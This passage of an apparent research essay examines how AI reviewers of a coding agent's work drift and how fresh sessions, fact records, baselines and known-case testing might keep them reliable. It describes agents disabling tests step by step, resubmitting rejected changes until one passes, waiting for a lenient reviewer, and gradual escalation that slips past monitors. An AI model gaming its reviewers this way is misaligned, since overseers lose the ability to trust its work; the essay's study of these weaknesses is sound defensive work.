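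A more capable model would not help the second reviewer. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, applies a standard result about how well any judge can do with the information it has. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good work a judge approves and the share of bad work it blocks, so guessing scores 50 percent. The limit is

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

Total variation distance (TV) measures how different good and bad work look to a reviewer, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they never look alike. Step two and step seven look identical to a reviewer that sees only the current change, so TV is 0 and no such reviewer can tell them apart better than chance.

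### When the reviewer needs the history

Conversations can have the same problem. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of three-message conversations about photographs. In some pairs, only the first message differs. In one, about a photograph of people near a cliff edge, the user first asks either about safety precautions or about where to push someone off, and later asks which parts of the rock might give way. A model that saw only the later question could not tell whether it came from the reasonable conversation or the alarming one.

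In other conversations, the user starts harmlessly and the harmful purpose emerges by the last message. Fifteen models had to pick the user's purpose from four descriptions. Fourteen of them identified a harmful purpose less often when it emerged gradually than when the user stated it at the start, and the other scored close to chance on both kinds of conversation. GPT-5.2 got 75 percent right in the gradual conversations and 94 percent in the others, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 83 and 96 percent. The two sets contain different conversations, so gradual escalation may not explain the whole gap. Recognizing the purpose also did not guarantee a safer reply. Opus 4.5 recognized the purpose more often when it was clear from the start, but scored slightly lower for safety in those conversations.

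### What a long history costs

A reviewer that remembers everything can become less reliable even if its standards don't drift. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 miss a coding agent's dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when those actions follow 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

Long histories also make it harder to keep track of totals, which the ten-step example requires. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three models 100-turn tasks such as keeping a budget or tracking stock across warehouses. Every turn reported new events and asked a question with an exact answer. The model saw either the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers, or only the latest turn and a correct summary of the current state.

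| Model | Whole conversation, turns 1–5 | Whole conversation, turns 21–100 | Summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 8% | 71% |

Accuracy also collapsed in conversations where the questions stayed easy, so harder questions were not the cause. These models are fairly weak, and stronger ones would probably stay accurate for longer. Still, a reviewer that had to work out the number of disabled tests from a month of messages could lose count even with the rule visible.

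### Comparing the options

Developers can change what a reviewer sees in several ways. The table applies each option to the ten-step example.

| Option | What the reviewer sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, change only | One more test off | Accepts all ten steps |
| Fresh session, whole product | Every test that is off | Stops at step four if it counts them |
| Record of facts | The total, without past verdicts | Stops at step four |
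| Rule restated | The same as before, plus the rule | Depends on what it compares |
| Original baseline | The first version beside the latest | Stops at step four if it compares totals |
| New reviewer | Whatever its predecessor left | Depends on the notes |
| Known-case testing | Some changes with known verdicts | Does not stop the agent, but can reveal a reviewer that accepts too much |

### A fresh session for every review

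A fresh session removes every earlier verdict and argument, but the reviewer must reread the work. The evidence that fresh sessions improve reviews is mixed. In Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, the fresh judge stayed close to human scores. Song found that a fresh-session review was reliably better than a second review in the same session, but not reliably better than a single review.

The fresh reviewer should see the whole product, not just the change, so that it can count the disabled tests. But some rules, such as a limit of three emergency releases a month, concern events that can't be seen in the product.

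A fresh reviewer also has no record that it rejected the same change yesterday, so an agent can keep resubmitting a bad change until it gets through by chance. The software that passes changes to the reviewer could limit resubmissions without showing the reviewer its earlier rejections. That would avoid the harsher scoring that Kapetanovic and colleagues found when judges were shown a failing score.

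A reviewer that starts in a fresh session can also lose its independence once somebody argues with it. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), one model reviewed code and a fresh critic checked the review. In one case, the first model approved code with a real bug and the critic objected. The first model replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review omitted the bug.

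Qiu and Gill then changed the instructions so that the critic had to say whether it could cite code for an objection. If it couldn't, the reviewer had to find code that confirmed or refuted the objection. On 100 real code changes, F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer. They found the problem and tested the solution on the same benchmark, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

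### A record of facts without past verdicts

In the ten-step example, the reviewer needs to remember only one number. A program can keep that number up to date and show it to a fresh reviewer with each change.

Şenol's summaries are the best evidence that such a record works, although they removed the old answers, shortened the context and supplied the correct state at the same time. A separate experiment comes closer to removing only the verdicts. Three models attempted 48 math problems whose details arrived over several turns. GPT-4o-mini solved 90 percent when it saw only the user's messages and 69 percent when it also saw its own earlier replies. Mistral-7B fell from 35 to 6 percent. Llama-4 Scout fell from 96 to 85 percent, which could be chance. So a model can do better with the facts alone than with the facts and its own past answers. It is unknown whether the same is true of approvals.

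Research on software review also offers some support. Xu cites work by Hills and colleagues in which tracking suspicious build-up across code changes worked better than showing monitors more history. In that work, tracking cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped a group of monitors from 93 to 47 percent.

Old cases can still skew a reviewer's judgment after their verdicts are removed. In Yao and colleagues' refund experiment, DeepSeek became stricter after seeing past requests that deserved approval, even with the decisions hidden. The record should therefore contain totals, dates and unmet conditions rather than a collection of similar cases. For the menu change that went in while the test server was down, a good entry would be "menu change merged without tests, tests due Thursday," because it shows that the tests still have to be run. The entry "untested menu changes acceptable" would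 instead turn that exception into a new rule.

Leaving verdicts out is safer than keeping them and asking the model to ignore them, since Kapetanovic and colleagues found that such warnings worked only some of the time. But it has costs:

- Someone has to decide in advance which facts matter. A count of disabled tests would miss an agent that left every test on and rewrote them so that they always passed.
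- A model that writes the record itself may leave out the important part, as the memory systems did when they kept users' mistakes and dropped the corrections. Şenol's summaries came from an exact solver, and he expects a model's own summaries to do less well.
- Where a rule leaves room for discretion, a reviewer without precedents may treat similar cases differently. One compromise is to show it only precedents that somebody has checked again.

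### Restating the rule

Reminders are easy to add, and they help when a model has lost track of an instruction. Anil and colleagues' reminder almost eliminated the effect of 205 bad examples. In very long transcripts, reminders after each action helped monitors catch obvious attacks but not subtle ones.

Reminding the first two reviewers in the ten-step example that the limit is three does not help, because they already have that limit but apply it to the wrong number.

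General reminders to be careful can also raise caution without improving judgement. MTMCS-Bench tested five defenses on the small model Qwen3-VL-8B. One defense, adding safety instructions to the prompt, raised the model's safety score from 2.9 to 4.1 out of 5 in conversations where the user stated a harmful purpose at the start. But the model correctly identified 54 percent of those purposes, down from 76 percent without the instructions.

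It works better to tell the reviewer exactly what to check. Xu tested nine models on leaks of private data that anyone could spot, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. Their average accuracy rose from 59 to 84 percent when Xu told them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. For the agent's tests, the instruction would be to count every test that is turned off and compare the total with three.

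(Developers with access to a model's internal activity could also limit its movement along the Assistant Axis, but the evidence that this helps in long conversations comes from a few case studies.)

### Comparison with the original baseline

A baseline is a fixed version or limit that the reviewer compares with the latest work, no matter how many versions the reviewer has accepted since. A fixed baseline addresses the mistake at NASA most directly, because an accepted exception never becomes the new baseline.

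Having the baseline available is not enough. In Xu's main experiment, a system answered a customer's request for a personal detail but sometimes gave another customer's detail. The right and wrong answers looked equally plausible. Xu varied what the monitor could compare the answer with and whether it had an explicit rule for doing so.

| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instructions to imagine running the request again and compare the answers | 50.4% |
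| The correct answer, but no comparison rule | 68.2% |
| A real second run, with other customers' data changed, and a comparison rule | 90.0% |
| The correct answer and a comparison rule | 100% |

The second row resembles the situation at NASA, which had the original design on file but did not compare the damage with it.

However, a comparison catches leaks only in the parts of a reply it covers. When Xu's monitors compared just the requested detail, they caught 99.7 percent of leaks there but only 1.4 percent of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared the whole reply, they caught 90.4 percent of the leaks elsewhere, but they also flagged 75.7 percent of clean replies, because a model rarely words an answer the same way twice.

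Baselines also go out of date. If the company has good reason to allow five disabled tests, someone other than the reviewer must be able to raise the limit. They should make that decision separately from any pending change. Even this is only partial protection, since NASA signed a document each time it waived the constraint on the O-rings.

### Replacing the reviewer

Replacing the reviewer can mean starting a new session of the same model or switching to a different model. A new session helps only if it doesn't inherit the old verdicts. Several models that took over a drifting stock portfolio continued the drift, and NASA's acceptances of deviations stayed in place after the people who had made them left.

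A different model may also have different blind spots, but it applies a different standard. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared how two versions of Google's Gemini scored the same answers and summaries. The newer version was more lenient on eight of nine measures, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two versions gave identical scores between 63 and 84 percent of the time, depending on the measure. Asking the older version to be stricter made a larger difference, lowering one average by 0.23.

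A company that changed its reviewer every month might therefore replace slow drift with monthly jumps in either direction. An agent could also get a rejected change approved by waiting for a more lenient reviewer. The evidence on rotating human auditors is too mixed to support any particular rotation interval, and nobody seems to have compared rotation schedules for AI reviewers.

### Testing the reviewer on known cases

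Whatever a reviewer remembers, someone needs to check whether its standard has shifted. Consistent answers and coherent reasoning are poor evidence that it hasn't. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed in Şenol's experiment, its repeated answers to the same question became more alike, and its reasoning stayed nearly as coherent as before. Someone can instead use known-case testing, which gives the reviewer work for which people have already decided the correct verdict. The cases should include good work as well as bad, because a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score on bad work alone.

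Airports already test their baggage screeners this way. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns right afterwards that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many airports take screeners who miss too many images off the job until they have retrained and passed a test.

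The tests may improve a reviewer's attention as well as measure it. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for letters that seldom appeared, and added test images that always contained a target. Students then found more of the targets in the ordinary images, with detection rising from 68 to 76 percent in one version. But when every test image contained a T, students got no better at finding an O. A reviewer tested only with examples of disabled tests might similarly stay careless about who can read customer records.

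Li applied known-case testing to AI judges. People had scored 200 items in advance, and the current judge rescored one of them for every five ordinary items. When Li switched to the more lenient Gemini, the tests detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With only 50 human-scored items and one test for every 20 ordinary items, they detected it in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

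Small changes take many tests to detect. Şenol gives a formula for the smallest drop in accuracy that a given number of answers can reveal. Rearranged, it gives the number of known cases, *n*, needed to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from p₀ to p₁, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm:

n ≥ [(1.64 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

Detecting a drop from 80 to 60 percent correct takes about 29 cases with known answers, and detecting a drop from 80 to 70 percent takes about 109. In Li's experiment, the lenient Gemini had typically scored about 500 ordinary items before the alarm went off. At 100 changes a week, a reviewer would have applied the wrong standard for about five weeks.

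The formula also assumes that someone checks the results only once. A common method repeats a standard statistical test after every new result. Li found that, on one dataset, this method raised false alarms in 75 percent of streams where nothing had changed. Li's own method, which allows for constant checking, raised them in 3 percent.

These tests would still miss drift caused by past approvals, which is the kind that matters most here. Li's judge scored each known item in a separate call with no shared history, so the tests could detect only changes such as a new model or new instructions. To detect the effect of past approvals, a company would have to add the known cases to copies of the reviewer's current context. But testing copies would lose the benefit that Becker and colleagues found, which depended on people seeing the test images during their ordinary work. Nobody appears to have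 tried this with a long-serving AI reviewer.

Realistic tests are also hard to make. When 51 screeners rated 600 of their airport's test images, Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that 34 percent looked unrealistic in some way, such as a gun lying in full view on top of a purse. A screener who recognizes a test may do better on it than on a real bag, and a model may likewise do better on a test it recognizes than on a real review. Real changes from the company's past would make better tests than invented ones.

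An AI model's approval is not enough to show that a test set is sound. Two leading models certified all 40 parts of an early version of Xu's benchmark as sound, but in 25 of 28 comparable pairs the wrong answer was the larger or later value. A simple count exposed the flaw, which invalidated three of Xu's findings.

Finally, someone has to use the test results. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that airports' records of these image tests were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. It also found that the agency in charge had not analyzed the results nationally. If an AI reviewer fails a test, everything it has approved since it last passed is in doubt. Restarting the reviewer may restore its standard, but the changes it approved stay in the product until someone reviews them again.
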